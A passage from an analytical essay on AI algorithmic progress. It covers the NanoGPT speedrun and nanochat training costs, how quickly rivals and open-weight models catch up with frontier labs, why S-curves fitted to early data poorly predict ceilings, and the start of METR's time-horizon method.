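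A change can also stop helping once another is added. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 attempts by AI agents to reduce the number of training steps in a related contest for optimisers. After adding a change, the best agents retested the earlier ones and removed any that no longer helped. One agent removed two changes it had used to set its previous record. The best agent lowered the number of steps from 3,290 to 2,726, while the best human entry has a claimed result of 2,600. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, so their progress came from selecting and combining ideas similar to known ones.

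The results of the re-tests and the contest are therefore compatible. Researchers can publish a twofold gain that comes from a poorly tuned baseline, and it can stay in the literature. In the contest, such a gain would disappear as soon as someone tried to add it to a well-tuned program. The small gains that remain can add up to a large one, but only because contestants keep testing them together.

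### From $43,000 to $73

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, used many ideas from the speedrun in nanochat, a program for training small language models. In 2019, OpenAI trained the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, on 32 of Google's TPU v3 processors for 168 hours. At $8 an hour each, that cost about $43,000. Karpathy (2026) reports in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* that a model trained with nanochat slightly exceeded GPT-2's average score on 22 benchmarks after about three hours on eight H100 chips, at a cost of $73. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year.

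In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses how this breaks down:

| Source | Guessed reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning methods | 5× |
| Engineering for the chips | 2.5× |
| Better data | 8× |

These factors multiply to 600. A fivefold gain from learning methods over seven years is about 26% a year, which fits Byrnes's view that the core algorithm has improved slowly since the Transformer. But he chose the numbers to check whether the total could fit his view, and other combinations would fit it too. Hardware, software, methods and data all changed between the two training runs, so the costs alone can't show how much each contributed.

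*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (Gundlach, 2026) gives a higher figure for hardware, about 10-fold, based on the H100's advertised peak speed. For the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, that peak applies only when half the connections are zero in a fixed pattern. Otherwise the peak is half as high and the improvement is 5- to 6-fold, close to Byrnes's guess.

The figure for data is harder to check. GPT-2 trained on web pages linked from Reddit, while nanochat used a carefully filtered collection of educational pages. Gundlach compares GPT-2 with an earlier replication by Karpathy, which used similar educational text and matched GPT-2 on one benchmark with less than a third as many training tokens. However, OpenAI had probably trained GPT-2 on the same pages about ten times, while the replication didn't repeat its data. Gundlach suspects that better text alone would account for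 a two- to fourfold gain. If he is right, part of Byrnes's eightfold gain from data came from using data better rather than from better text.

### Why a small target may not represent the frontier

The speedrun keeps the model small and the target fixed, so it can't show the benefit of a method that becomes useful only at a much larger scale. The MIT team estimates that scale-dependent changes produced most historical progress, but Gundlach finds no clear example of them among the speedrun's improvements. He estimates that methods for training a GPT-2-sized model improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026, almost the same as the MIT study's rate for a similar, fixed amount of compute.

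Some of the speedrun's improvements may also fail in larger models. Jordan says the limit on prediction scores, for example, is unlikely to scale. In October 2024, he applied the contest's methods to a model of 1.5 billion parameters, and it matched GPT-2 on one benchmark 2.5 times more cheaply than Karpathy's version at the time. The same methods had made the small model train about 3.5 times as fast. The two tests used different targets, but they suggest much of the gain remained after a 12-fold increase in model size.

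Other improvements need new settings at each model size. Karpathy found that settings tuned on small models didn't always suit larger ones. In Mintlify's account of a later nanochat record, doubling the batch size helped cut training time by 5%, because the old batch size had suited a smaller model.

Testing is also far cheaper in the speedrun than at the frontier. A training run takes less than two minutes, so contestants can repeat it many times to confirm a 1% gain. METR points out that a company may need millions of dollars of compute to see whether a change to pre-training helps its largest model. It can't afford to repeat that experiment for every small idea, so it must rely largely on smaller models. In Wen and colleagues' tests, results from smaller models overstated the benefit of Muon, with a speed-up of 30% compared with about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters.

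## How quickly advances are copied

In the NanoGPT contest, record holders publish their code, so a good idea reaches every other contestant at once. Frontier companies publish much less, yet rivals often release something similar within months. Some people cite this speed as evidence that frontier advances are mostly small changes, arguing that a rival couldn't reproduce a large advance so soon. To judge that argument, we need to know what the rival did, because "copying" covers several different activities.

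### What counts as copying

The simplest way to copy an advance is to reimplement a published method. Google's 2017 paper described the Transformer well enough for other groups to build one. Reconstructing an unpublished method is harder, because a rival knows that something works, and perhaps roughly how, but has to find the rest by experiment.

A rival that uses distillation doesn't need to know the method behind an advance. Distillation originally meant training a smaller model on the probabilities that a larger one gives to every possible next token. People now also use the word for training on the larger model's finished text, which is usually all that outside customers see.

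A rival may also have found the idea independently. In 1922 the sociologist William Ogburn and the economist Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made separately, including calculus and natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture has supplied its parts. Robert Merton, another sociologist, proposed in 1961 that such "multiples" are the normal case in science. He thought many discoveries seem unique only because others working on them stopped when they heard that somebody had finished first. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 multiples, 179 of which had two discoverers and two of which had nine. AI companies hire from the same universities, read the same papers and buy similar chips, so multiples are probably common among them.

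### Three quick copies

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and kept its training method secret. DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model, 130 days later. By DeepSeek's own figures, R1 solved 79.8% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition, compared with 79.2% for the December version of o1. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, R1 scored 71.5% and o1 scored 75.7%.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that R1 matched o1 less closely. They ran benchmarks popular at the time and scaled the results so that the best model of the period scored 100. R1 was 12.1 points behind o1, and an updated R1 closed that gap in May 2025. Copying o1 therefore took either four months or eight and a half, depending on how closely a copy has to match the original.

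Some of this was probably independent discovery. By mid-2024, according to Cloutier and colleagues, every major laboratory was publishing research on using more compute for each answer. Moonshot announced a reasoning model on the same day as R1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement. All these times are measured from the announcement, but OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time earlier, so its real lead was longer.

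The protein-folding program AlphaFold 2 is a clearer case of reconstruction. Google DeepMind showed its results at a contest in late 2020 but described only the outline of its design. A small academic team built RoseTTAFold from that outline. They knew that AlphaFold 2 used attention and predicted a protein's shape directly from the sequences of related proteins, but they did not know the exact network, loss function or training techniques. Within seven months, RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, while AlphaFold 2 scored about 90%. The two teams published their papers on the same day in July 2021.

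The quickest of the well-known copies took a day. On 2 February 2025, OpenAI released Deep Research, which searches the web for many minutes and writes a report. Engineers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, gave themselves 24 hours to imitate it. Their version answered 55% of the questions in a benchmark called GAIA, against 67% for OpenAI's. They were this quick because they could buy access to the most expensive part, the language model, which was OpenAI's own o1. They wrote only the program that lets the model search and take notes, and didn't attempt the special training OpenAI had given its model for this work.

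### The slow case of GPT-4

GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The first rival widely accepted as its equal, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, followed a year later. In *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which compares models on unusual machine-learning tasks, the first open-weight model to reach GPT-4's level was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4.

OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret, so rivals may have had to rediscover parts of it. But nobody has since identified a new idea in GPT-4 comparable to reasoning training. GPT-4 was mainly much larger than earlier models, and a rival needed chips, money and engineering skill to train one of similar size. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Mixtral 8x22B, which the French company Mistral released 13 months later, used perhaps a ninth of that and scored 121 on the Epoch Capabilities Index,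 five points below GPT-4. Meta trained its 405-billion-parameter model on about 16,000 H100 chips, and few other organisations had that many at the time.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Anyone can test open-weight models, so they offer more systematic evidence of how quickly rivals catch up in general than individual cases do. Chinese companies make most of the leading open models, so estimates of how far open models lag and how far China lags are largely based on the same models.

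A lag can be measured in two directions. Suppose a company releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 120 in July, and the best open-weight model reaches 100 in August. The backward-looking gap is seven months, because the company reached 100 in January. The forward-looking gap runs from July until an open-weight model reaches 120. If open-weight models gain two points a month, that will be the following June, a gap of 11 months. The two gaps are equal only if both sides improve at the same steady rate. Most published figures are backward-looking, because the forward-looking gap has to be forecast.

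Epoch AI measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each day in a period, it takes the best open model available and counts back to the last date on which no closed model was clearly better, then averages the results. The average lag was about three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and four months from January to May 2026. A statistical near-tie counts as catching up, which shortens the lag. If the open model must have the higher score, the 2026 figure rises to six months.

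Several others have made estimates since. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects. Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking skills in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, as did Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, for Epoch AI. A blogger, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, placed Moonshot's Kimi K3 on two general indexes. The most recent count is by the machine-learning researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

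| Estimate | Measure | Open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best each day, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Epoch Capabilities Index | Best each day, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| CAISI | Benchmarks in five subjects | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| AISI | Hacking tasks | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01 | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
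| scaling01 | Epoch Capabilities Index | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Barry | Hacking index | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 3 |

The measured lag depends on the day it is counted. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind by Raschka's count. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Counts made on the day of a release therefore show the followers' lag at its shortest. Raschka's release-day figures for other leading models include 95 days for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model.

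Chinese models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its release, according to scaling01's projection. That gap is longer than the one for Kimi K3, which was about five months behind on the same index. The projection uses estimated scores for both models and assumes the recent trend continues.

### Why the lag can look too short

The largest disagreement is over DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about level with American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its own set of benchmarks before seeing any results, and found the model level with GPT-5, which was released eight months before V4 Pro.

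This may be partly because developers can train for public tests. On GPQA Diamond, a public test, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. The scores were 46% and 63% on a mostly private set of abstract puzzles, and 44% and 60% on a private programming test that CAISI wrote. Developers can collect or generate thousands of problems resembling those in a public test and train on them, which raises the score more than it raises general ability. Closed-model companies can do this too, but Epoch AI thinks open-model developers do it more aggressively. Some of the difference may also arise because the private tests covered different skills.

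A modest amount of tuning to the test can remove months from a developer's measured lag. If the frontier rises 15 points a year on some index, a developer that gains five points this way appears four months closer to the frontier than it is.

In 2026, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* after Kimi K3 came first in a test of web-page design and third on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, which compares commercial models. A few months later, in the autumn, Artificial Analysis rebuilt the index so that developers couldn't train on most of it, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*. On the new version, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

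The lag is also measured from public release dates, so companies that hold back their best models for safety testing look closer to their rivals than they are. Anthropic's staff were using a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it.

### Whether copying makes up for less compute

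A company can copy advances quickly and still be unable to compete on equal terms. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as two of its Chinese rivals, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. In Epoch AI's April essay, Ho asks whether a company with a tenth of the compute can make up the difference by using it better. His main point is that to close the gap, a trick has to help the company with less compute more than the one with more. If both get twice as much from their compute, the gap remains tenfold.

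He doubts that reconstructing the leader's methods passes this test. The richer company can also learn from its followers, since it can read an open model's technical report as easily as anyone. A company that learned every detail of a new method on the day of its release would still need, say, three months to train a model with it, while the leader kept advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu AI also use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, whereas they would need few experiments if copying replaced research. Methods that work better at larger scale, as the Transformer seems to, also favour whoever has more compute.

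Distillation helps followers more than the leader, since the leader has no stronger model to learn from. DeepSeek used about 800,000 of R1's worked answers, roughly 4 billion tokens, to train much smaller models made by Alibaba. R1 solved a set of competition problems 79.8% of the time. The smaller models solved them 72.6% of the time with 32 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 28.9% with 1.5 billion, so a model can be too small to learn what the larger one can do.

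Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, though several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on distillation. If Anthropic is right, MiniMax alone collected more than 10 million exchanges, which could amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used. Ho guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models tend to be weaker on tasks that need a lot of factual knowledge, and a company that wants good reasoning across many kinds of task still has to run its own reinforcement learning.

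We can roughly check this against the measured lags. Suppose frontier training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed by a factor of three to ten a year, the range from the lowest to the latest central estimates for language models. Together, these amount to a 12- to 40-fold gain a year. A company with the same methods but a tenth of the compute would be seven and a half to 11 months behind. That is close to CAISI's eight months, which would mean Chinese companies have copied the methods almost completely but haven't overcome the shortage of compute. A true lag of three or four months would need a further explanation, such as distillation. The calculation assumes that scores depend only on compute and methods, so it can't settle which lag is right.

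A more direct test may be under way. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and that the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies. It gives an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, from three to six months now. If it does, the two causes will be hard to separate because both restrictions came at about the same time.

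### Whether catch-up is getting faster

Cloutier and colleagues think open models are catching up with closed ones faster than they used to. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and find that the time open models took to match the first closed model of each era has roughly halved from one era to the next. In the first era, that model was GPT-3.5 Turbo. By their tests, no open model matched it until Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI first offered GPT-3.5 Turbo to programmers. In the reasoning era, the gap was eight and a half months. In the present era of agents, which carry out long tasks on a computer, Kimi K2.6 overtook Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

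With only three eras, the trend depends heavily on the choice of starting model. Cloutier and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 because experts considered it the first reliable agent, although GPT-5.2 scored higher on their tests. Open models took six months to match GPT-5.2, and a fall from eight and a half months to six is well short of a halving. The first closed model of an era is also an easier target than the current leader. Between them, OpenAI and Anthropic now release a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the first era, so they have released several more by the time an open model matches the first one. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests.

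Other measurements disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that the lag in hacking skills had narrowed from between six and ten months in 2025 to between four and seven, but it warns against applying this to other abilities. Epoch AI's general figure rose slightly. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, published in June 2026, Dborin (2026) extended a straight line through the gaps on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that it reached zero on that date. He didn't take this very seriously, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed at just under five months throughout. When the date came, Raschka put the gap at 93 days on a related index.

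The lag can also shrink because the leader slows down. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI spent much of the time after GPT-4 making it cheaper and faster rather than more capable, which gave others time to reach the same level. If progress at the frontier stopped, every competent rival would eventually catch up, however slowly it copied.

### From quick to small

An advance that rivals copy quickly can still be large. Reasoning training gave a gain of about tenfold, by the central estimate, and DeepSeek had a working version within five months. Muon, the optimiser that gave speed-ups of 1.1 to 1.4 times in careful re-tests, took longer to reach the largest models even though its inventors published it. It appeared in October 2024, and Moonshot's Kimi K2, one of the first very large models known to use it, came out nine months later. Rivals took a year or more to match GPT-4, though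 as far as anyone knows it contained no single new idea as important as reasoning training or Muon.

In these cases, speed seems to have depended on how easily rivals could learn the idea and try it. OpenAI announced that o1 had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, and showed that its scores rose with more training and more time to think. This brief disclosure was enough for rivals to know that the approach worked and was worth serious effort. They could test it on a language model they already had, whereas matching GPT-4 meant paying for a huge training run from scratch. Large gains may also be copied faster because everyone notices them and wants the same. If a company quietly makes its training 5% cheaper, rivals may never find out.

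Quick copying is better evidence of where an idea came from than of how large its effect will be. A rival that reproduces an advance in a few months probably had most of the parts already, as was true of reasoning models, so the advance is likely to be a small variation on known ideas. Such an advance can still have an enormous effect, as the lists of multiple discoveries show. Newton and Leibniz both had the mathematics they needed for calculus, and Darwin and Wallace had both read Malthus's essay on population.

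Hanson's argument about insights that fit on one page even suggests that quick copying could be a sign of large ideas. If a few such insights made up most of AI, rivals would catch up fast. Thousands of small unpublished refinements should be much harder to reproduce, since a rival would have to rediscover them one at a time. Distillation makes this test unreliable too, because a company that trains on Claude's answers gets some of the benefit of every refinement Anthropic has made, however many there are.

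## Why the early part of an S-curve says little about its ceiling

Some forecasters try to predict a plateau by fitting an S-curve to past progress and reading off its ceiling, as Ge, Bastani and Bastani did with METR's time horizons. In 2021, Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong, Rebecca Gorman and Rei England explained mathematically why such forecasts tend to be poor until the curve has passed its inflection point. Before then, the ceiling usually has very little effect on the data. In some S-curves it has no effect at all, so even perfect measurements wouldn't help to estimate it.

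### A worked example

The simplest case is the logistic curve, which follows the equation

*y*′ = *k* · (1 − *y*/*L*) · *y*

Here *y*′ is the speed at which the level *y* rises, *L* is the ceiling, *k* is the proportional growth rate when *y* is far below *L*, and the bracket is the damping term. Without that term, growth would be exponential.

If *y* starts at 1, the solution is

*y* = *E* / (1 + (*E* − 1)/*L*)

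where *E* = exp(*kt*) is the level that an exponential would have reached by time *t*. While *E* is small compared with *L*, the logistic curve is below the exponential by a fraction of about (*E* − 1)/*L*. Suppose *y* doubles each year at first, which means that *k* is about 0.69. After three years *E* is 8, so the shortfall is about 7% if the ceiling is 100 and 0.7% if it is 1,000.

| | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
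|---|---|---|---|
| Level after 3 years | 7.5 | 7.9 | 8 |
| Level after 5 years | 24 | 31 | 32 |
| Level after 10 years | 91 | 506 | 1,024 |
| Inflection point | 6.6 years | 10 years | never |

A 10% measurement error would hide the differences at year three. By year five the lowest curve has separated from the others, but a ceiling of 1,000 still makes only a 3% difference.

Even the gap at year five is less useful than it looks, because the forecaster doesn't know the exact growth rate and has to estimate it from the same data. An exponential that starts at 1.04 and grows by 90% a year stays within 6% of the lowest curve at every yearly measurement up to year five. A forecaster with a 10% measurement error could easily accept this exponential and predict a level of about 640 for year ten, when the true level is 91.

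More data can solve this problem if the process is logistic. In *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, Armstrong points out that a logistic curve has only three unknowns, so three perfect measurements determine it. If the measurements are imperfect but have independent errors, enough data will distinguish the curve from an exponential.

### When the growth rate and the ceiling matter

We can also calculate how much each unknown affects the level at different times. Raising the growth rate by 1% raises the level by about *kt*(1 − *y*/*L*) per cent. Raising the ceiling by 1% raises it by about *y*/*L* per cent, once the curve has been growing for a few years. As *y* approaches *L*, the first effect shrinks towards zero and the second approaches its maximum of 1%. For the curve with a ceiling of 100, the effects are:

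| Year | Level | Effect of a 1% higher growth rate | Effect of a 1% higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.5 | 1.9% | 0.07% |
| 6.6 | 50 | 2.3% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 91 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| 13 | 99 | 0.1% | 1.0% |

Early data therefore help estimate the growth rate, and late data help estimate the ceiling. *Differential methods for assessing sensitivity in biological models* reports the same pattern in a simulated tumour over 1,000 days. The cancer cells' birth rate had its greatest effect around day 200, and the maximum size that the tumour's surroundings could support mattered much more later.

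*Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* tests this on coral growing back after damage. The team started with a logistic curve that other researchers had fitted to field data, which rises from 0.7% of the area to about 80%. They generated artificial measurements from this curve, with realistic errors, and tried to recover its constants. When they estimated the growth rate and the ceiling together from measurements at only 2.7 and 6.8 years, the range of plausible values was extremely wide, even though half of the measurements came after the inflection point at about five years. The coral covered about 8% of the area at the first date and 66% at the second, and both a fast-growing reef with a low ceiling and a slower one with a high ceiling would pass close to those levels. When the team used only the later measurements, at 6.8 and 11 years, they instead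 could not determine the growth rate and the starting level.

### Damping that starts late

In all these examples the forecaster at least knows the equation. Sandberg and colleagues obtained a stronger result by replacing the logistic damping term with a general function *H*(*y*):

*y*′ = *k* · *H*(*y*) · *y*

*H* is close to 1 when *y* is small and reaches 0 at the ceiling, but it can take any path in between. In the logistic curve, *H* falls steadily from the start. It could instead stay at exactly 1 until *y* reaches half the ceiling, then fall in a straight line to 0. In that case, if *y* starts at 1 and initially doubles each year, it reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 in the first five years, whether the ceiling is 100, 1,000 or there is none. The curve with a ceiling of 100 separates from the others only when it reaches 50, after 5.6 years. Until then the curves are identical, so no measurement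 can reveal the ceiling, however precise it is.

This curve also shows no sign of damping before its inflection point, because growth speeds up until the level reaches half the ceiling and only then slows.

Statisticians would say the ceiling isn't identifiable from the early data. *Think before you fit* (2025) calls a quantity structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the available data can. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable, but early on it usually isn't practically identifiable, though better measurements can help. If damping starts late, even perfect data from before it starts wouldn't determine the ceiling.

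Adding some flexibility to the logistic equation doesn't by itself cause this. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* examines an equation with an extra constant that lets growth be slower than exponential from the start. Perfect data would still determine both this constant and the final size of the epidemic, but only because the equation fixes how damping depends on the level. A forecaster who doesn't know the right equation can't be sure that even perfect data would determine the final size.

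In *Why sigmoids are so hard to predict*, Armstrong compares five kinds of damping. He gives all five curves the same level and slope at the start, so they look very similar around that point, but their ceilings range from 0.5 to infinity.

| Share of growth lost to damping | Share lost at a level of 0.01 | Share lost at a level of 0.1 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| √(*y*/2) | 7% | 22% | 2 |
| *y* (the logistic curve) | 1% | 10% | 1 |
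| (*y*/0.5)² | 0.04% | 4% | 0.5 |
| 0 until *y* = 1/3, then 3*y* − 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none |

The curve with the most early damping has the highest ceiling of the four that level off. The one with the lowest ceiling loses almost no growth at a level of 0.01. So a forecaster who measured early damping accurately might still draw the wrong conclusion about the ceiling.

We have good reason to expect damping to come late in practice. Armstrong gives the example of a new technology, whose first buyers are enthusiasts. The inflection point comes much later, when cautious buyers start to give way to even more cautious ones. If enthusiasts and cautious buyers behave differently, we can't use sales to enthusiasts to predict when the market will fill up.

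Small clusters of tumour cells grown in a laboratory are another example. While a cluster is small, nutrients reach every cell and it grows exponentially. Once it passes a certain size, cells near the centre begin to starve. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* fits several equations to simulated data from a model of this process, using 22 measurements from the first five days. These were enough to estimate the growth rate, but they showed only that the maximum size was larger than any size already observed.

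Using the wrong equation caused much less error in the estimated ceiling when the data covered the whole curve. The simulated clusters eventually reached a radius of about 320 micrometres, and the wrong equation, a logistic curve, gave 316 when fitted to error-free data from the full 21 days. It overestimated the growth rate by 21%, but its ceiling was nearly right because the clusters had almost stopped growing by day 21.

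### The inflection point that keeps moving

Sandberg and colleagues also simulated an epidemic and fitted S-curves to the data available at successive dates. The fitted inflection point stayed close to the date of the forecast until the true inflection point arrived. Someone who relied on these fits would have repeatedly predicted an imminent slowdown, as forecasters of peak oil have done, before the prediction finally came true.

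Data that show no inflection point rule out one well in the past but hardly restrict when one could occur in the future. Small irregularities in the latest measurements can then greatly change the fitted date. The fitting method can also favour an early inflection point. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, reports from more than 15,000 fits to historical data that fitting programs are biased towards a low ceiling, which also makes the inflection point early, and that errors in the data worsen the bias. To compensate, Modis fits each series several times with different weights on the data and normally keeps the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

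He is still much more optimistic than Sandberg and colleagues about forecasting with S-curves. With Alain Debecker, he fitted 40,000 simulated curves and found that if the data cover about half of the fitted curve, with an error of about 10% in each measurement, the estimated ceiling is accurate to within 20% at the 95% confidence level. But this assumes that the process is logistic and that the data cover half the true curve, and the forecaster has only the fit as evidence of that coverage. If the true ceiling is ten times higher than the fitted one, the same data cover a twentieth of the curve, and the 20% margin doesn't apply.

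A visible bend can be misleading too. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, studied the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain, where a lockdown had started to slow the spread of the disease. In their model, uninfected people enter confinement at a rate *q* and leave it at a rate *p*, so in the long run a fraction *p*/(*p* + *q*) of them remain exposed. If each infected person would infect *R*₀ others without a lockdown, the epidemic shrinks only when

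*R*₀ · *p*/(*p* + *q*) < 1

Otherwise, the curve bends, and cases then grow exponentially at a slower rate until few uninfected people remain. The two outcomes can look much the same while the curve is bending.

When Castro and colleagues fitted the model to cases up to 29 March 2020, they calculated a 26% chance that the lockdown would make the epidemic peak. In the other 74% of their simulations, it only slowed the growth. Cases peaked around 18 April, but the government had imposed a stricter lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't mean the 26% was wrong. The stricter lockdown illustrates another problem with extending a curve, which is that people may respond to the forecast, or to the same facts, and change what happens next.

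They also generated error-free data from their model, using constants for which the lockdown fails. With those constants, cases at first double in less than two days and later take about a month to double, which could easily look like a plateau even though growth is still exponential. When the team fitted the model to the growing phase, the possible futures still varied widely, and in 3% of them the lockdown succeeded. They conclude that better data wouldn't solve the problem. However, their fitting procedure allowed for measurement errors even though there were none, so this result resembles the practical difficulty with a logistic curve more than the strict impossibility that late damping can cause.

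### After the turn

It is mathematically possible to recognise an inflection point after it has passed. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* refitted curves to the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto as cases accumulated, and could detect its turning points five to ten days after they happened. One of these was the start of a second wave, so a forecaster who correctly recognised that the first wave was slowing might still have been wrong to think that the outbreak was ending.

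Estimates of the second wave's ceiling also improved quickly after its turning point on 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the estimated final number of cases was 223 (range 200 to 247). The estimate was 271 four days later and had settled at about 249 by 6 June. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation* similarly found that estimates of the final size of the Zika epidemic in Brazil converged once the data extended slightly beyond the turning point.

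Even after the turn, the end can be hard to date. With three weeks of data from after the Spanish peak, Castro and colleagues could still only narrow the date when cases would drop below 1,000 to a range of about three months. Frequent data also helps. The Toronto researchers could refit their curve every two days, but a forecaster who gets only a few new measurements a year will take much longer to recognise a turn.

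### Knowing the ceiling from elsewhere

Forecasters can do much better if they have information about the ceiling that doesn't come from the curve. For example, a disease can't infect more people than there are in the population, and epidemiologists can often be more precise. If each patient would infect three others in a population with no immunity, and people mix at random, the epidemic starts to shrink once two-thirds of them are immune. People don't actually mix at random, but data on their contacts, or on similar diseases, can improve the estimate.

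When the ceiling is known, Armstrong recommends drawing a pure exponential up to it and then estimating how much later the real curve will turn. In the example that starts at 1 and doubles each year, the exponential reaches half of a ceiling of 100 after 5.6 years. The curve with late damping turns then and the logistic curve turns a year later, so for these two shapes, not knowing how damping works makes a difference of only one year.

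A rough estimate of the ceiling can also be useful, because raising the ceiling tenfold delays the logistic curve's inflection point by only 3.3 years. A forecaster who knows that the ceiling is between 100 and 1,000 can narrow the inflection point to between 6.6 and 10 years. If the ceiling could be between 100 and a million, the range is 6.6 to 20 years.

Outside information about the date of the turning point can also help. Mosquitoes spread Zika, and in Brazil their numbers fall to a low level from May each year, so the modellers could assume that the 2016 epidemic would turn before then. When they fixed the turning point at the start of February, March or April, their estimates of the final size converged as more data arrived. Assumed dates closer to the true one gave estimates closer to the one based on the full data.

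Many measures of AI have no obvious equivalent of a population. The definition of METR's time horizon, for example, sets no maximum task length.

### The case for using an exponential

Because the ceiling is so hard to estimate, some forecasters prefer to fit an exponential and use it only for the near future, since they know growth will eventually slow. They argue that the ceiling of an S-curve fitted to early data depends mostly on measurement errors and an arbitrary choice of damping, so the curve looks more realistic without being more accurate. An exponential needs only a starting level and a growth rate, which early data can determine fairly well.

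In the worked example, someone who measured the first three years accurately and expected the doubling to continue would forecast a level of 32 for year five. That is 3% too high if the ceiling is 1,000 and 31% if it is 100. For year ten the forecast would be 1,024, about twice the true level with the higher ceiling and 11 times with the lower one. An exponential forecast therefore works well while the level stays far below the ceiling, but the forecaster doesn't know how long that will be.

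Critics reply that an exponential never shows when the trend will end, and that many people who publish one don't mention an end. Readers may make long-term plans as if growth will continue indefinitely. Leaving out the ceiling avoids a specific wrong prediction, but someone who invests all their savings because of the trend will still lose money when it stops. The critics would prefer a rough estimate of the ceiling with a wide range around it.

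Both sides have a point, and a forecaster can accommodate them by using the exponential for a stated period and giving a separate range for when growth will slow. An exponential has to end at some point, but as *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* warns, that is no reason to expect the slowdown just when somebody happens to be analysing the trend.

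## Curves fitted to AI progress and how they fared

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons and concluded that the inflection point had passed eight months earlier. METR fits an exponential to the same kind of data and sees no slowdown. Newer models have since gone well past the S-curve's ceiling. But METR's measurements became less reliable over the same period, and other measures of progress give differently shaped curves.

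### How METR gets a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and used software to score every attempt. One of the shortest tasks, at three seconds, is to identify which of four files is a script. A nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

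METR measured the length of most tasks by paying skilled professionals to do them and timing their work. The professionals spent 2,529 hours on more than 800 attempts. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that one very slow attempt can't distort much. For 21 tasks, researchers had to estimate the length instead.

Each model then tries each task about eight times, and METR fits this formula to its results:

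*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

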